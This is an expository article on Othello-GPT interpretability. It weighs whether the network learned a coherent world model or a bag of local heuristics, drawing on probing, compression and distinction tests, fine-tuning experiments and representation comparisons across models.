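Cao and colleagues estimated a 7.1% chance that the model makes at least one illegal move by move 58, or roughly 0.13% per move if spread evenly. Their figure caption describes the 7.1% as the probability for the next move, but their appendix defines the curve as cumulative. A cumulative probability grows as moves are added, so its rise towards the end of the game does not show that late positions are harder.

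Cao and colleagues also had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its own probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. The 7.1% figure is lower partly because it covers only games that are still legal and leaves out positions where the player due to move has to pass, which is where confusion about whose turn it is should be greatest.

None of these figures directly tests for gaps in the pattern detectors. Without a detector for some pattern, the network would give too little probability to a legal move, but its first choice could still be legal. An illegal first choice means that something else, such as a wrong disc on the internal board or a detector that fired by mistake, promoted an illegal move. A better test would look for legal moves with unusually low probability and check whether they depend on patterns that no known neuron covers.

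## Whether many local rules amount to a world model

Researchers use "world model" for at least three different claims, so even a complete list of the network's rules would not settle whether it has one. The first claim is that the network's activations encode the board and its predictions depend on that encoding. The second is that it computes the board and the legal moves by one short procedure. The third is that its predictions depend only on the game's state, so two move sequences that lead to the same position get the same predictions from then on.

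Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues argued that the network represents the board. Their probes and edits support this directly, but neither group worked out the procedure that produces the representation. The 2024 report agrees that the network represents the board and disputes only that a short procedure produces the representation. Definitions of "world model" often cover more than one claim. Yuan and Søgaard, for example, call it "a representation or a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism". A homomorphism also has to preserve how the world changes, so each move must take the network's representation of one position to its representation of the next.

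### Whether the rules have a short description

A commenter on the 2024 report objected that any procedure looks like a mass of local checks once it runs in parallel. A program can find the legal moves in Othello with a few nested loops over every square and direction. A processor running that program performs a long series of local checks, and the only trace of the loops is the order of the checks. If the checks all run at once, as they would in a transformer layer, that order disappears too, and someone who examined only the hardware would find hundreds of separate detectors and no algorithm.

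For example, the 960 usable board patterns make a long list, but one instruction generates them all: take every playable square, every direction and every run of opposing discs that fits on the board.

The commenter drew the distinction using an idea from circuit complexity, the study of computation by networks of simple logical gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size, and these need not resemble each other. An unrestricted family can solve problems that no program can, because each circuit can have the right answers built in. Theorists call a family uniform if a single program can generate all its circuits, and that program is the algorithm even if each circuit looks messy. For Othello-GPT, the question is then whether a short description can generate its rules.

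Othello-GPT handles only one board size, so uniformity doesn't literally apply to it. Any finite list of rules also has a program that generates it, even if the program just contains the whole list. The test is therefore the length of the shortest such program. The network has a bag of heuristics if that program is about as long as the list, and an algorithm laid out in parallel if it is much shorter. This standard is hard to reject on the 2024 report's own terms, since the report contrasts heuristics with an algorithm that has "a short description length".

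L1N421's failure to carry over to column 5 doesn't settle this, because a parallel version of the loop program would also need a separate detector for each column. A better test is whether other neurons apply the same rule elsewhere in a regular way. Random games have the same statistics after a half turn of the board or a flip across either long diagonal, and these changes take A4 to H5, D1 and E8. A network with a regular plan should therefore have neurons like L1N421 for those three squares, with similar strengths. The 2024 report doesn't describe a search for them.

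The findings so far look untidy. Two other neurons in layer 1 overlap with L1N421 on the same column, some pattern neurons respond to several patterns, and Maar could not rebuild the flips from neurons matched to exact rules. A program that generated this network would have to specify these irregularities. But they could be noise around a regular structure, and nobody has measured how far the rules compress. Training rewards accurate predictions and doesn't directly reward a short generating program. The commenter thought it would be very interesting if training favoured networks that a short program could generate anyway.

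### Same board, same continuations

Researchers can test whether a network behaves coherently without knowing how it works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, each position is a state.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can be very misleading. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, a model that always gives each column the same probability will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. The check also can't show whether a model distinguishes two positions that allow the same next moves and differ only in what is legal much later.

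Their compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same board and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different boards, where some continuations are legal after one list but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the correct list. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one list that are in fact legal after only that list. There are too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers sampled 30 for each comparison. They counted a move as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%. A pair of lists failed the compression test if there was a single mismatch.

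They applied both tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also had each network play out games while replacing some of its moves with other legal ones. These detours were either random or the legal move the network ranked lowest. The next table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

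| Training games | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship network plays legally only while the game resembles the ones it learned from. This may be because strong players avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones. But the championship set is also much smaller, with 132,588 games against about 23.8 million synthetic ones by Yuan and Søgaard's count, and the comparison can't show whether the kind of games or their number is responsible.

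The synthetic network's success has limits too. The boards in the compression test had to appear in at least two of 1,000 random games, which favours early positions. Detours are also a fairly mild challenge. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained a chess network on 10 million random games and tested it against several kinds of opponent. The network made an illegal move in 52% of games against an opponent that always chose the legal move the network ranked lowest, and in 67% against one that played at random. Against an opponent that searched for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply, the figure was 97%. They did not run this test on Othello.

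Still, the network that did so well is the version trained on random games, the same one the 2024 report analysed. If that report is right about the mechanism, a large collection of local rules can produce nearly coherent play. The network's behaviour is therefore not evidence against the heuristics account, which gives no reason to expect incoherent play.

### Learning new tasks from the board

A network might use the board to predict moves but for little else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small, artificial tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its predictions for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

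If the network learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should predict the same label for two move lists that lead to the same board, and its predictions for different boards should be unrelated. The scores below measure these two properties, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. "Pretrained" networks had already learned to predict Othello moves, while "untrained" ones started from random weights. The transformer has 12 layers, so it is not Othello-GPT.

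| Architecture | Same board, untrained | Same board, pretrained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello did not make the transformer more consistent about identical boards, and it made the transformer worse at separating different ones. Its first choice of move is legal 99.9% of the time, so good predictions don't guarantee a high score on this test. The researchers suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Consistent with this, the transformer separated different boards less well when they allowed the same moves (0.458) than when they did not (0.625). Networks trained to output the whole board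 often produced one that contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves. This resembles the earlier finding that Othello-GPT sometimes determines the legal moves before its board is fully correct.

The score for different boards is hard to interpret. Random labels don't depend on how similar two boards are, so a perfect score requires a network to treat boards that differ by one disc as unrelated. A network that stores the board square by square would naturally predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its score. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike overall, which could explain part of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625.

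The same-board score is more informative. A network that learned only from the board would score 1, so 0.703 means the order of the moves still influences what the transformer learns. This is compatible with the near-perfect compression score of Li and colleagues' network. A network's activations can contain the move history as well as the board, and further training can use either, even if the original move predictions depend almost entirely on the board. All the inputs were openings of at most ten moves, so the result may not hold for later positions.

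The same paper also has results that favour the world model. The researchers trained the networks on three tasks that depend on the board in a simpler way, and pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on all of them. It rose from 75.4% to 95.6% at judging which colour has more discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% at judging whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a similar question about the edges. The transformer had learned something useful about the board, although it didn't use that knowledge when the labels were arbitrary.

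Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 report as support, describing its finding as heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". But the report treats the board as a real intermediate step in the network's computation and describes how the network works it out. It does not test how the network learns new tasks.

### Discs that do not matter yet

At any point in a game, some discs could change colour without affecting which moves are legal next, so a network doesn't need to represent their colour to predict the next move as well as possible. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained their own Othello network and found that probes read such squares less well than squares that do affect the next move. The gap appears at every layer and grows with depth.

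They explain both the gap and why the network represents these squares at all. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, and three kinds of error can shape the representation at a given move. The first is error in predicting the next move. The second is error at later positions in the game, whose attention heads read information from this one. The third is error elsewhere, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that learns to track a square where this improves predictions will also run where it doesn't.

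To measure each contribution, the researchers trained the network twice with the same starting weights and data. At every step of the second run, they calculated how far each source of pressure moved the representation towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive values mean the source helped.

| Source of pressure | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
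|---|---|---|
| Next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later positions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Predicting the next move has no clear effect for squares that don't affect that move, but the other two sources still help. The result supports Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks favour distinctions between legal moves, but also qualifies it, because the network learns the remaining squares too.

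Othello-GPT can poorly represent a disc that doesn't affect the current move and still make legal moves later. It has all the earlier moves as input at every turn, so it can work out the disc again when it matters instead of carrying one finished board through the game. This may be why a network can represent parts of the board poorly at times and still play coherently over a whole game.

### Agreement across models

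Yuan and Søgaard conclude that their results are considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing work. They showed that seven language models can learn to make legal moves, and they also compared the models' internal representations. To do this, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. For models trained on synthetic games, the average similarity ranged from 74.2% to 93.1% when they fitted the map on matching positions, and from 72.6% to 97.2% without matched pairs. The models also tend to give neighbouring squares similar representations.

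This method avoids a weakness of probes, since researchers don't have to choose labels such as "black" or "mine" in advance. It also reduces the chance that the original results were a quirk of one architecture. But two models can have similar representations that don't match the board, for example because both track the move number or which squares are occupied. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves, so what they had in common was not yet an accurate representation of the board.

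The models did worse on the paper's harder test, which required them to produce two moves in a row. After full training, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%, compared with less than 0.1% for a single move. The study is good evidence that different networks converge on similar representations of Othello. It has little bearing on the 2024 report's claim, because similar representations can come from either a short procedure or thousands of rules.

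### Consequences for interpretability

Othello-GPT became one of the successes of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because probing and editing worked so well. But both methods would give the same results whether the network ran one procedure for flipping discs or added up the outputs of thousands of local rules.

Probing without editing is even weaker evidence. Balogh and Jelasity attacked their chess networks with moves chosen to make the probe misread the board. For the networks with the three largest training sets, 81% to 98% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read. The researchers concluded that the board has little causal role in most of their models. But their probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, edits to the middle layers have an effect and edits to the last two layers don't, so the chess networks may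 also use a board in earlier layers.

If the heuristics account is right, a full explanation of even this small network could be thousands of rules long. Nobody could check such a list by reading it, so researchers would have to test it by rebuilding the network's behaviour from the rules, which "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" describes as planned work. Finding a few neurons that follow simple rules is not enough, because a search for simple rules selects the neurons that have them.

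Some researchers think this is how neural networks work in general. In *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, Sodium (2024), a pseudonymous writer, proposed that interpretability should take heuristics as its basic unit, whereas many researchers look for features, the individual facts or concepts that a network represents. Sodium defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that is learned from the training data and whose output later layers can use. Explaining a language model's response to one input might take between a thousand and a million of them, Sodium guesses. Sodium concedes that for Othello-GPT it might be enough to say the network has learned a world model and ignore the underlying rules. But larger models probably have flawed world models, and studying the rules could show where the flaws are.

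Sodium also points out the proposal's main weakness, which is that an unlimited bag of heuristics can describe any computation. The claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics is easier to test. Sodium adds that the evidence so far is biased, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures.

Very long explanations would also be a practical problem for work on large models. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult and that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

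Othello-GPT may be an extreme case of a network relying on many local rules, because it is very large for its task. The 2024 report "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" raises the concern that this size gives it room to memorise many separate rules, and notes that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games. A smaller network might have to store several features in the same neurons, as language models seem to do, or find a real algorithm. One reader of the report suggested training a narrower network on fewer, more varied games, while another expected a much larger network to combine its rules into a more unified whole.
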